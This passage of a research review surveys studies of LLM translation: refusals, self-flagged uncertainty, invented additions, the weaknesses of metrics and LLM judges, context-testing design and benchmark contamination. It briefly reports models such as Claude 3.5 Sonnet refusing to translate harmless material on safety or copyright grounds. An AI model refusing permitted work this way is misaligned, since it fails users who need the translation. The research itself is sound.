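*Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested whether five models would decline tasks they could not do. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and one each from Google, Meta and Alibaba. The tasks included translation between English and 202 other languages, and the researchers explicitly permitted the models to refuse. The short-story prompt, for example, told the model to answer "unable to perform this task" if it could not write the story.

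The models rarely used this permission. Across translation, stories, language lessons and programming, they typically attempted more than 94% of the requests, and often more than 98%. At 94%, the refusals would cover only about 12 of the 203 languages, even if they all fell in the weakest ones. GPT-5.4 had the best translation scores, but these averaged only 35.4 chrF++ out of English and 45.5 into English, so many of the translations must have been poor.

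The study did not test prompts without the permission, so it can't show whether the sentence increased refusals. Mukherjee and colleagues also used an older translation system to translate the prompts into other languages, so some models may have received a garbled instruction. Even so, permission was not enough to make models decline reliably. The tendency to refuse seems to depend heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused to translate Dinka in the study by Bansal and colleagues, although the prompt did not offer that option.

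Part of the problem may be that models can't reliably identify which languages they handle well. Mukherjee and colleagues asked each model in 20 slightly different ways to list its supported languages. Llama 4 Maverick listed between 1 and 183 languages, depending on the wording. After they checked whether the model could write a sentence in each language, only English remained in every list.

### Whether a model can find its own doubtful words

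Declining a whole translation is a crude response when only one word is uncertain. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) tested whether models could identify the doubtful parts of a translation. They used translations by Aya23 and Llama3-70B from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian, in which human annotators had already marked the errors. In a separate prompt, they asked each model about its confidence in its own translations, without telling it that they were its own.

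The model was asked to mark its doubts in five ways. In one, it listed the doubtful parts of the translation. In the other four, it rated every word or every token, either with a number from 0 to 1 or with one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain". Two further measures were taken from inside the model, namely the probability of each token and how widely the model's probabilities were spread over the alternatives.

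Each method's F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong tokens that the method flags). A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Aya23 | Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Spread of probabilities | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| List of doubtful parts | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Number for each word | 0.13 | 0.16 |
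| Label for each word | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Number for each token | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Label for each token | 0.12 | 0.11 |

All the methods did better than chance, but none was good enough to rely on. A model that flagged half the wrong tokens, with nine false alarms for every correct flag, would also score about 0.17. The methods that rated whole words flagged too much punctuation and too few nouns and names. This is a serious weakness for a text like Galen's, where most of the dangerous errors are in nouns.

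The models' stated confidence also correlated only weakly with the internal probabilities that produced the translation. The highest average correlation was 0.17, where 1 would mean that both measures always ranked words in the same order.

These results may be too pessimistic for rare terms in current models. Both models date from 2024 and made few errors in these well-covered languages, which made the errors harder to find. The annotators also marked minor faults unrelated to missing knowledge. A newer model that marks unknown terms while translating might do much better, but Marashian and colleagues left marking in the same session for later work.

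### Useful explanation and risky invention

A rule to add nothing would stop a model from inserting "North Korea's" into a sentence about a missile program, but it would also stop it from expanding "NSW" to New South Wales. In their study of text that models add to translations, Vasileva and Sim regard the first as a risky confabulation and the second as something a good translator would do. They class refusals and comments on the translation as detached output, and distinguish two types of addition that stay closer to the source:

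- **Partially detached:** a translation with extra text, such as "Translation into Italian:".
- **Minimally detached:** a largely correct translation with a couple of plausible extra words.

They tried to detect these additions with two programs. One was a model that estimates translation quality, which they had trained further on artificial examples of added text. The other was the aligner that flags two or more unpaired words in a row. These are the results on five of their seven test sets:

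| Test set | Additions | Quality model: precision | Quality model: recall | Aligner: precision | Aligner: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public translations, mostly refusals and comments | 54 | 86% | 80% | 89% | 100% |
| Additions found during post-editing | 22 | 100% | 36% | 95% | 95% |
| Artificial openings such as "Sure! Here is a possible translation" | 695 | 100% | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| Problems found during development | 239 | 98% | 54% | 20% | 34% |
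| A few plausible extra words | 22 | 100% | 18% | 22% | 77% |

The aligner easily caught refusals and chatty openings. Small, plausible additions were much harder to detect. The quality model missed most of them, and most of the aligner's flags were false alarms. Across all seven sets, the two programs together found 88% of the additions with 77% precision. These figures overstate how well they detect subtle inventions, because nearly half the additions were the artificial openings. The artificial set also contained no clean translations, so any program would have had perfect precision on it.

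Neither program can distinguish an added explanation from an invented detail. A more useful rule than "add nothing" might be to expand an abbreviation or explain a reference only where the source makes the meaning clear, and to put any other addition in brackets. Vasileva and Sim did not test such instructions.

### How evaluation treats comments and refusals

A model that follows a rule to mark doubt may lose points for it. Vasileva and Sim, for instance, count it as an error when a model gives "1/3", notes that the fraction needs no translation, and then offers a way to write it in Japanese. Counting this as an error is reasonable for a customer who wants to paste the output straight into a document.

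Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, measured how much this affected rankings. They examined the output of eight language models in eight language pairs from the 2024 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Refusals were the most common departure from a plain translation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly refused over safety and copyright, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large often declined to translate things like web addresses and emojis.

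Comments mostly appeared with short sources that lacked context. In 83% of these cases, the model offered several translations, usually with a note on when each would be suitable. This can be sensible for a source like "Can you see it from the bank?", which has several correct French translations. But the competition expected one translation and scored everything in the output as part of it. Annotators most often marked these outputs as additions, omissions or non-translations, with penalties between 5 and 25 points.

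Briakou and colleagues then removed every source segment on which any of the models had refused or commented, which was less than 13% of the total. On an automatic metric, Gemini 1.5 Pro had been in the top group for two of the eight languages, and now it was there for six. The human MQM penalties also changed (lower is better):

| Model | German, all segments | German, without those segments | Spanish, all segments | Spanish, without those segments |
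|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.20 | 1.36 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.28 | 1.56 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

GPT-4 almost never commented or refused, and its penalties hardly changed when the segments were removed. Those segments were therefore probably not much harder to translate than the rest, and the other two models probably lost points mainly because of how they responded. Some of these penalties may still be fair. Refusing to translate a harmless post fails the person who needs the translation, but giving two labelled translations of an ambiguous phrase may be more useful than giving one.

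Briakou and colleagues found that the instruction "output the translation and nothing else" suppressed comments well. This makes models easier to compare, but it also removes any warning about a doubtful term, as in the Galen prompt. They also suggest a structured format that separates the translation from comments and alternatives. An evaluator could then score the translation by itself and check whether the terms the model listed as doubtful were the ones it got wrong.

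## How metrics and judges mistake fluency for accuracy

Researchers who change a model's prompt usually measure the effect with an automatic metric or another language model as a judge. These methods can distinguish a reasonable translation from a hopeless one, but they are much worse at detecting one wrong word in a fluent sentence, which is often the error that matters most in unfamiliar material.

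In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested metrics on errors of this kind. In one example, a question about who can distinguish the male and female crow, they changed "crow" to "pigeon". The new sentence reads as well as the old one, so only a comparison with the source or a reference translation can reveal the mistake.

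### Counting shared words

Suppose the reference is "Who can distinguish the male and female crow?" BLEU treats this as nine tokens, eight words and a question mark. With "pigeon" in place of "crow", the translation still shares 8 of its 9 single tokens with the reference, 6 of its 8 pairs, 5 of its 7 runs of three and 4 of its 6 runs of four. BLEU multiplies these proportions and takes the fourth root:

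(8/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6)^¼ ≈ 0.75

The wrong bird therefore scores 75 out of 100. A correct translation loses far more for using different words, a penalty already seen with the *El País* editorials:

| Translation | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Who can distinguish the male and female pigeon? | 75 | 86 |
| Who can tell a male crow from a female one? | 10 | 38 |

The second translation would get a BLEU score of zero without the smoothing that programs often apply to short texts, because it shares no run of three tokens with the reference. The wrong noun also lowers the score less as the text gets longer. In a 220-word passage that otherwise matched the reference, it would lower the score by about one point.

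### Comparing meanings

COMET is meant to avoid this problem. It predicts a human rating from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the source, the translation and the reference. The correct paraphrase about the crow should score well because its embedding should be close to that of the reference.

But "crow" and "pigeon" also appear in similar contexts, so their numbers are probably close too. The metric therefore has the alligator problem as well, and if it gives high scores to translations with different wording, it can easily give one to a translation that names the wrong bird.

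Some neural metrics, such as CometKiwi, use only the source and the translation. They can catch "crow" mistranslated as "pigeon" if the underlying model has learned the Chinese word for "crow". To catch a mistranslation of one of Galen's rare minerals, the metric would need to have learned a Greek word that probably appeared no more often in its training data than in the translating model's. It can still detect whether the English is fluent and on topic, but a translation with a substitution error is usually both.

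### What the metrics made of Galen

Zainaldin and colleagues ran seven metrics on the 60 translations of Galen that their experts had scored. These six show the problem most clearly:

| Translation | Expert score | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug book, passage 8, GPT-5 | 0 | 73.3 | 6.4 |
| Drug book, passage 8, Claude | 21.8 | 74.0 | 19.4 |
| Drug book, passage 3, Gemini | 88.3 | 72.9 | 14.9 |
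| Drug book, passage 6, GPT-5 | 95.7 | 75.7 | 9.1 |
| *On Mixtures*, passage 2, GPT-5 | 77.8 | 82.8 | 34.4 |
| *On Mixtures*, passage 2, Gemini | 99.7 | 83.2 | 32.5 |

The COMET scores of the translation that experts scored 0 and the one they scored 95.7 differ by only 2.4 points. Gemini's translation of the third passage met the lower pass mark, but its COMET score was below that of the worst translation in the study. Claude's failed translation had more than twice the BLEU score of GPT-5's excellent one.

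The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both are for translations of the same passage. GPT-5's version had two critical errors and Gemini's had none, but their COMET scores differed by only 0.4 points, and GPT-5's version had the higher BLEU score.

Whether the metrics looked useful depended on the book:

| Metric | Correlation with experts, drug book | Correlation with experts, *On Mixtures* |
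|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | .85 | −.10 |
| COMET | .62 | −.07 |
| chrF++ | .55 | .00 |
| BLEU | .42 | −.08 |
| BLEURT | .18 | .00 |

The correlations were higher for the drug book partly because of its two disastrous passages. In *On Mixtures*, where most translations were good, none of the seven metrics could separate the better ones from the worse. This is partly statistical, since correlations shrink when scores are close together. But someone choosing between two prompts for a strong model has the same difficulty, because most translations will be good with either prompt.

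COMET could still help decide which drug passages to check first, since its ranking of those translations was fairly close to the experts' (rank correlation .65). But a reader can't tell from a COMET score of 73 alone that a translation is unusable.

### Errors chosen by specialists

To test metrics, Quinjica and colleagues had three specialists review machine translations of 150 difficult passages of Classical Chinese. The specialists identified eight kinds of error that could mislead scholars. The researchers then edited translations by GPT-4o-mini so that each new version differed from the original by one error or one harmless change. They kept 1,031 pairs with an error and 334 with a harmless change, and used James Legge's 19th-century translations as references.

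The table gives each metric's average penalty for some of these changes, in standard deviations. MetricX-24 is a neural metric from Google. GEMBA uses a language model to rate the translation, and this version includes the reference in the prompt.

| Change | chrF | BLEU | COMET | MetricX-24 | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong noun ("crow" to "pigeon") | −0.36 | −0.27 | −0.17 | +0.28 | +0.87 |
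| Wrong title ("duke" to "king") | −0.33 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Wrong pronoun ("he" to "I") | −0.32 | +0.06 | +0.04 | +1.13 | +0.34 |
| Subject left out | −0.18 | −0.21 | +0.15 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Output in modern Chinese | +2.55 | +0.88 | +2.08 | −1.27 | +1.06 |
| Harmless: space removed from a name | −0.36 | +0.50 | −0.53 | −0.25 | −0.56 |
| Harmless: Chinese characters added after a name | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.49 | −0.31 | −0.73 |
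| Harmless: sentences divided differently | −0.42 | −0.23 | −0.67 | −0.56 | −0.74 |

Quinjica and colleagues interpret a negative number as meaning that the metric scored the altered version higher, which is probably wrong. The numbers for each metric average roughly zero, which suggests that zero represents an average penalty rather than no penalty. chrF also normally ignores spaces, so removing one from a name shouldn't change its score, but that change is listed as −0.36.

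Comparing numbers within a column is safer, because a good metric should penalise errors more than harmless changes. chrF hardly penalised a wrong noun, and no more than a missing space. GPT-4o-mini's wording probably often differed from Legge's already, so a wrong noun often removed no match. BLEU penalised the missing space much more than the wrong noun.

COMET penalised a wrong noun somewhat more than the harmless changes, but it penalised changing a duke to a king about as much as adding Chinese characters to a name. GEMBA gave the wrong noun by far the largest penalty relative to harmless changes. MetricX-24 was the most sensitive to errors overall, but it penalised output in modern Chinese less than any harmless change, even though the task was to translate into English.

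Quinjica and colleagues conclude that no metric reliably detects wrong titles. Slightly more encouragingly, MetricX-24 and GEMBA both penalised wrong titles more on average than the harmless changes, but averages don't show how often a metric would detect a particular error.

Giving a word its modern meaning instead of its classical one is a typical substitution error. In one example, a man "looking very serious" became one "looking very colorful". Only the version of MetricX-24 that compares a translation with the reference alone reliably detected these errors.

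### Whether metrics prefer fluency

It would be easy to conclude that metrics reward good style over accuracy. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, found that most of them lean the other way. They used translations from the 2023 and 2024 rounds of WMT in which annotators had marked the errors, and ranked the competing systems once by adequacy errors and once by fluency errors. The two rankings disagreed on 26% to 33% of the pairs of systems, depending on the languages. In those pairs a metric can agree with only one of the rankings:

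| Metric | Agreed with adequacy | Agreed with fluency |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi XXL | 78% | 22% |
| BLEU | 71% | 29% |
| COMET | 67% | 33% |
| MetricX-24 | 64% | 36% |
| Probability of the text under Gemma 3 | 38% | 62% |
| FluencyX, trained only on fluency errors | 22% | 78% |

The standard test of metrics also favors adequacy. WMT checks how well each metric reproduces the human ranking of systems, which is based on all errors together. The variance of the systems' scores was about three times as large for adequacy as for fluency, so adequacy largely determined the ranking.

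To balance the test, Shayegh and colleagues built artificial systems from the existing translations. The first contained the most accurate translation of every sentence, the second contained the next most accurate, and so on. They did the same for fluency. In this balanced test, CometKiwi XXL fell from first to seventh of 13 metrics, while the researchers' own version of MetricX rose from seventh to third. A metric's rank therefore depends partly on which systems the test includes.

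This bias towards adequacy may suit a user who cares mainly about accuracy. But the analysis used average scores for whole systems in widely used languages, and a metric that ranks such systems by accuracy can still miss an individual error, such as the wrong mineral in a translation of Galen.

FluencyX is given only the translation, with no source or reference, yet when one system was better in both adequacy and fluency, it picked that system 84% of the time. This suggests how a metric can do well on ordinary text without checking accuracy. The more fluent system is usually more accurate too, so a metric trained on such text can score well partly by rewarding fluency. Rewarding fluency stops working when a model translates unfamiliar words fluently but wrongly.

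#### Fluency and faithfulness in novels

In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) looked for a link between the two qualities in about 130,000 paragraphs from 106 novels. They compared human translations with those of Google Translate and TranslateGemma, an open translation model. To measure fluency, they replaced each word with its part of speech and trained a program to tell translated paragraphs from ones originally written in English. They considered a translation more fluent the more it resembled the English originals. They measured faithfulness with CometKiwi.

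When paragraph length was controlled for, more fluent paragraphs had slightly lower faithfulness scores in translations by humans (correlation −.08) and Google Translate (−.05). For TranslateGemma, the correlation was practically zero (+.01). A correlation of −.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in faithfulness scores, so even if the effect is real, fluency barely helps predict how faithful a particular paragraph is.

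The effect may also come from the metric. Griebel and Underwood suggest that CometKiwi may reward translations that closely follow the source's structure, which tend to sound less like original English. Without human judgments of faithfulness, we can't tell whether this or a real trade-off explains the study's result. Neither measure is well suited to finding substitution errors, since swapping "crow" and "pigeon", both singular nouns, would not change the fluency score.

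### Translating back again

People who can't read the target language sometimes check a translation by having it translated back and comparing the result with the original. If "crow" has become "pigeon", the back-translation should contain the Chinese word for "pigeon", and a careful reader of Chinese would notice. The error would be harder to detect with a program, because back-translation also replaces many correct words with synonyms. A program that compares meanings may again treat the two birds as nearly the same.

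Translating the output back into Greek doesn't reveal some errors. If a model wrongly links a Greek plant name with "mint" in both directions, the back-translation contains the correct Greek name and the error goes undetected. The same happens when the model only transliterates a word, such as *elelisphakos*.

Griebel and Underwood used back-translation to check CometKiwi. They had TranslateGemma translate its own English back into the source language and measured how much of the meaning survived. The results agreed well with CometKiwi's scores. However, both measures compare texts through multilingual models, so they may miss the same errors.

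*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) tested back-translation on Pali, the language of an early collection of Buddhist scriptures. Three models translated 15,493 passages into English. Three stronger models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) then labelled 3,000 of the translations, with a published English translation for reference, and found major errors in 207. Metzger deliberately included many risky passages, so 207 in 3,000 isn't a normal error rate.

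Metzger then tested how many of these errors a reviewer would find by checking the fifth of the translations that looked riskiest. None of these methods used the published translation:

| Method of choosing what to review | Major errors found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% (expected) |
| Back-translation, compared with the source by chrF | 67% |
| Rare source wording and disagreement with other models' translations | 71% |
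| Both of the above | 73% |
| Ratings by models of the translators' own class | 79% |
| Ratings by stronger models | 95% |

Back-translation found far more errors than random choice would have, but it added little to the simpler method. The two methods found 139 and 147 major errors, with 128 in common. Back-translation is probably most useful when someone already has a reason to check a passage closely.

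### Language models as judges

The ratings in the last two rows came from GEMBA, which prompts a language model to score a translation against its source from 0 to 100. Unlike BLEU, this kind of judge can recognise that a crow is not a pigeon and that the difference matters. But if the model can't interpret the source word, it has to rely on what seems plausible, so it may miss a fluent substitution, which was generated to be plausible.

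In the Pali study, the stronger judges did almost as well on difficult passages as on easy ones. They rated a translation with a major error as worse than one without 96% of the time in the third of passages with the rarest wording, and 98% of the time in the third with the most common. But the published English translation is freely available online, so the judges may have seen it in training. If they did, they would do less well with a text that nobody has translated.

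The 95% in the table is also too favorable, because the three models that gave the ratings had also labelled the errors. Metzger therefore labelled 500 translations by hand. Under the models' labels, the stronger judges had a 97% chance of rating a translation with a major error as worse than one without. Under Metzger's labels, this fell to 92%. For judges in the same class as the translators, it fell from 89% to 79%. The 500 translations included many difficult cases, which may explain part of the drop.

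In the study, reviewing the riskiest tenth of translations found 82% of major errors according to the models' labels, but only 47% according to Metzger's. The lower figure is better than it looks, because 91 of the 500 translations in the smaller set had major errors, so a reviewer who checked 50 could have found at most 55% of them.

#### Valid variation or error

Judges also have to decide whether an unusual translation is wrong. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, studied this with three published English translations of each Pali passage. Four models translated 1,700 passages, and the researchers converted every translation into a list of numbers. They calculated the average of the three human translations and then a measure they call drift:

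drift = distance of the model's translation from this average ÷ mean distance of the human translations from it

A drift of 1 means that the model's translation is about as far from the average as a typical human one. Three other language models judged the 1,203 translations with a drift above 1.5:

| Drift | Translations | Valid | Minor error | Major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–2 | 726 | 79.9% | 12.3% | 7.9% |
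| 2–3 | 353 | 68.6% | 17.8% | 13.6% |
| Above 3 | 124 | 34.7% | 13.7% | 51.6% |

Most of the moderately unusual translations were valid. In one passage, a monk explains that he seeks alms without first enjoying worldly pleasures, because he doesn't know when his time will come. One model's translation of the passage had a drift of 4.67. It included the phrase "therefore I beg without having enjoyed", which is terse but correct.

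A serious error in another passage had a drift of only 2.48. The daughters of Māra, a tempter in Buddhist stories, promise to capture the Buddha and bring him under their father's power. In the model's translation, they threaten to capture their father.

Translations closer to the human versions also contained major errors. One of the researchers labelled 200 translations with a drift below 1.5 and found major errors in three. If the true rate is between 1% and 2%, the 5,597 translations that the judges did not assess contain roughly 55 to 110 major errors, compared with the 169 that the judges found.

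#### How well the judges agreed with people

Both Pali studies compared the judges' majority verdict with one author's labels of "valid", "minor error" or "major error". Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect.

| Study | Translations compared | Same label | Kappa | Errors found by judges | Errors found by author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With three references | 300 | 80.0% | .422 | 51 | 73 |
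| Without references for the ratings | 500 | 72.4% | .559 | 287 | 190 |

The author had called 227 of the 300 translations valid, so a judge that called everything valid would have scored 76%, only slightly below the 80% reported. Agreement was better on whether a translation had a major error (kappa .649), but there were only 15 major errors, of which the judges found 10.

The judges in the first study missed about half of the errors, while those in the second reported about 100 too many. The models, instructions and samples all differed, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered most. An error rate from model judges can therefore be too high or too low, and it needs checking against human labels for the same kind of text. Those labels came from one person in each study, and another expert might have distinguished variation from minor error differently.

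### When people disagree too

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared four models with several human annotators instead of one. The table gives F1 scores for marking the same errors in English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations, where 1 would mean perfect agreement:

| Errors marked | Two people | A model and a person |
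|---|---|---|
| Any error | .51 | .39–.44 |
| Major errors | .45 | .31–.43 |
| Minor errors | .33 | .12–.17 |
| Mistranslations | .37 | .32–.37 |
| Additions | .26 | .11–.21 |
| Omissions | .36 | .06–.30 |

The models came close to the level of human agreement on mistranslations, but that level was itself poor. They did much worse on minor errors, and most also did much worse on omissions. The four models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, were not the strongest available in 2026, and two ran with reasoning switched off, so stronger judges might do better.

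Agreement on overall scores was also low. Almaghout and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Nearly all the results were below .667, the minimum researchers often require even for tentative conclusions, whether the annotators were people or models. Almaghout and colleagues note that this threshold may be unrealistic for such a subjective task.

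For English to Egyptian Arabic, however, the human raters agreed almost perfectly with one another (alpha above .90). They gave a score of zero to the translations in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, which made up about 60% of the total. The models gave these translations high scores because the meaning was right, although the prompt specified a zero for the wrong variety. Agreement between the models and the human raters was worse than chance.

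In translation from English to Maasai, a low-resource language of East Africa, different people's scores agreed very little with each other or with models' scores. Even human scores may be an unreliable standard for testing a metric or a judge in such languages, where invented content is most common.

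## How to test whether added context made a translation more faithful

A translation can score well on a metric and still name the wrong plant, so a test of added context needs annotators who read the source text. It also needs several translations of the same passages by the same model, each made with a different prompt. Comparing a prompt that includes the context with one that leaves it out can show whether the translation improved or got worse, but finding out why takes at least two more prompts.

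### Four versions of each passage

Suppose the passages come from the old herbal of the earlier examples, and the context is a 300-word note with a glossary. The model translates every passage under four conditions:

| Condition | What the prompt adds to the bare request |
|---|---|
| No context | Nothing |
| Relevant | A note on the herbal, with entries for ten plants in the passage |
| Irrelevant | A note of equal length on a shipbuilding manual, with entries for ten nautical terms |
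| Answers removed | The note on the herbal, with entries for ten plants that are not in the passage |

Invented average scores of 80, 90, 79 and 82, in that order, would break down like this:

| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant minus no context | −1 | A longer prompt, with any distraction it causes |
| Answers removed minus irrelevant | +3 | Knowing the subject and the kind of text |
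| Relevant minus answers removed | +8 | The entries for these particular plants |
| Relevant minus no context | +10 | All three effects together |

The irrelevant condition can change the conclusion completely. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* compared several kinds of context for English-to-German translation of TED talks. The context was always five sentence pairs, or random tokens of the same length. These are COMET scores for two of the models:

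| Model | No context | Random tokens | Pairs from another talk | Preceding pairs from the same talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 85.8 | 85.2 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| Llama-2 13B | 76.0 | 56.8 | 81.6 | 82.8 |

Llama-2 seems to gain 6.8 BLEU points from the preceding sentence pairs, but pairs from an unrelated talk also raised its score by 5.6 points. It scored only 2.1 without context, so the pairs probably helped mainly by showing it the task. EuroLLM's gain was small, but all of it depended on the context coming from the same talk. Random tokens are a poor control because they can disrupt a model's output in a way that no real document would.

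In the answers-removed condition, an answer can remain in an example translation that happens to mention the same plant, so someone has to search the whole prompt for it. The Komi-Yazva study reduced this risk by taking its examples from other stories. The table replaces the glossary entries with others because deleting them would also shorten the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) removed the dictionary, the example translations or the grammar passages from a small model's context, and found that removing the dictionary did the most damage. This ranks the three kinds of help, but each removal took away subject matter and length along with the answers.

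### A false entry as a further check

Leaving the glossary in and telling the model to ignore it doesn't work, as Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) showed in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*. They gave nine models false meanings for 150 common Mandarin nouns, such as that the word for "programmer" means "apple", and had them translate sentences containing those nouns into English.

The models used the false meaning in 75% of their translations. They still used it in 60% when the prompt told them to ignore any new rule, and in 64% when the sentence clearly suited the real meaning, as in a sentence about employment. Changing "means" to "may mean" lowered the overall rate to 57%.

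In a baseline test without any false meaning, the models gave the usual translation of the noun 86% of the time in a suitable sentence but only 71% in an odd one, so the false meaning did not cause all of the failures. After the researchers excluded words that a model had not translated normally in the baseline, the models still used the false meaning in 72% of cases.

Adding a false glossary entry to the herbal test would help show whether the model relies on the glossary. Suppose the model writes "sage" when the glossary correctly gives "sage". If it writes "mint" when the entry is changed to "mint", it was following the glossary. If it still writes "sage", it probably knew the word already or worked it out from the passage, so the correct entry contributed little to the translation.

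False context can also reveal an effect that the other comparisons miss. On a test of German pronouns, *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* found that EuroLLM got 29.7% right without context and 29.6% with it. But accuracy fell to 21.8% when the nouns that the pronouns referred to were replaced with nouns of another gender. So the model was using those nouns, and some other effect of the longer prompt probably cancelled the benefit.

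The context should be in the same position in every condition. Wu, Court and Elsner found that 75% of translations used a false definition when two copies of it were side by side between the instruction and the source sentence. The rate was 87% when one copy came before the instruction and the other came after the source sentence.

A result for one model and reasoning setting may not apply to another. When told to ignore the false meaning, GPT-5.5 used it 29% of the time with reasoning off and never with reasoning on, while two Qwen models used it almost always with reasoning on.

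### Marking errors without knowing the prompt

Annotators should check each translation against the source and mark the type and severity of every error, without knowing which prompt produced it. Zainaldin and colleagues did this for translations of Galen. They also put the translations in random order and scored only terminology and accuracy, so graceful English could not raise the score of a translation that named the wrong drug. If style also matters, other annotators can score it separately.

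Annotators may still guess the condition. A translation made with the glossary might use unusually precise plant names, and an annotator who expects the context to help may then overlook an error elsewhere. Researchers can check for this by asking the annotators, after they finish, to guess which condition produced each translation. With four equally common conditions, annotators who can't tell them apart should be right about a quarter of the time. If they do much better, their expectations may have influenced the marks.

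Someone who has marked one version of a passage will find errors more easily in the next, so the order of the versions should be random. If different people mark different versions, each person should mark equal numbers from all four conditions, so that one strict annotator doesn't inflate a single prompt's error count.

### One passage, several verdicts

Suppose a 200-word passage has 12 minor errors when the model translates it without context. With context, it has 4 minor errors and 1 critical one. The number of errors has fallen from 12 to 5, but the MQM formula gives:

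- **Without context:** 100 − 100 × 12/200 = 94
- **With context:** 100 − 100 × (4 + 25)/200 = 85.5

If a critical error counts for w points, the two versions score the same when 4 + w = 12, which gives w = 8. The context looks helpful when w is less than 8 and harmful when it is more.

Published schemes fall on both sides of that line. The scheme of Freitag and colleagues has no critical level, so it would probably deduct 5 points for a dangerously wrong ingredient. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared sets of weights that deducted 9, 10, 15 or 25 points for a critical error. A Japanese industry scheme described in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* deducts 100.

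| How to score the passage | Without context | With context | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 12 | 5 | With context |
| Critical error costs 5 | 94 | 95.5 | With context |
| Critical error costs 10 | 94 | 93 | Without, barely |
| Critical error costs 25 | 94 | 85.5 | Without |
| Critical error costs 100 | 94 | 48 | Without |
| Pass mark of 85, with the usual cost of 25 | Pass | Pass | Neither |
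| The same, but any critical error fails the passage | Pass | Fail | Without |

The pass mark is also a choice. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a buyer of legal translation might want at least 99.5 on this scale, and a buyer of informal technical help 97.2. Both versions would fail either standard. It is best to choose the weights and the pass mark before anyone sees the results, because afterward it is easy to pick a scheme that favors the preferred prompt.

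The error rate should be calculated per word of the source text. Context often leads a model to add explanations, so dividing by the length of the translation would bias the comparison by lowering the error rate simply because the translation is longer.

Scores also usually have a minimum of zero, which Magdy and colleagues include in their formula. GPT-5's worst Galen passage had 13 critical errors in about 215 words. If a glossary had removed four of them, the penalty for the remaining nine would still have exceeded 100 points, and the score would have stayed at zero. The error profile therefore has to accompany the score.

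### Whether the model has seen the answer before

If a model memorised a published translation during training, it may translate the passage well without context, leaving little for the context to improve. A note naming the author and title might also help the model recall that translation. The note would then seem to make the output more faithful, but it wouldn't help in the same way with a text nobody has translated.

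*From LLM to NMT* (Enis and Hopkins, 2024) reported an early check of whether a commercial language model's training data included the test sentences. The paper tested Claude 3 Opus on FLORES-200, a public set of sentences translated into about 200 languages, and on BBC articles published after the model's training data ended. The two sets differ in difficulty, so comparing Claude's raw scores would have shown little. The paper compared Claude's lead over two conventional systems, Google Translate and Meta's NLLB, on each set. For translation into English, that lead was about one or two percentage points larger on FLORES, which suggested that Claude's training data included FLORES.

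Google's scores for translating out of English were suspiciously high on the new BBC articles, perhaps because BBC journalists had started their translations from Google's output. A reference translation can therefore inflate one system's score even if no model was trained on it.

*Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect under more controlled conditions by training models with and without test sentences in their data. Training on source sentences together with their translations raised BLEU scores by up to 30 points in a model with 8 billion parameters and about 9 in one with 1 billion. Training on only the sources or only the translations had a smaller and less consistent effect. About 10% of the test examples were already in the public training data before the researchers added any.

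Rewording the source doesn't reliably prevent a model from reproducing a memorized translation. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Bloomz, a model trained on FLORES. They replaced the source sentences with versions that another model had translated back from Portuguese. Bloomz still scored above 60 BLEU when translating the reworded sentences from five widely used languages into Tamil. On other texts, its English-to-Tamil score was close to zero.

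Tan and colleagues suspected that names helped trigger the recall. When they replaced every name in the source, Bloomz's BLEU scores fell by 10 to 20 points. But they compared the output with the original references, so even a perfect translation would have lost points for the new names. Llama also lost about 10 points, though it had reportedly not seen FLORES. An original name that reappears in the translation after being removed from the source would be a clearer sign of recall.

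Overlap between test and training data can come from stock phrases as well as from leaks. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) found that five models scored 29 to 47 BLEU points higher on test items whose translations also appeared in the training data. Some of these translations were stock phrases, such as the German "Werde gekocht" (roughly "let it be boiled"), which occurred 87 times in the training data, from many different papyri. Short formulas are easier to translate, so memorization may not explain the whole gap.

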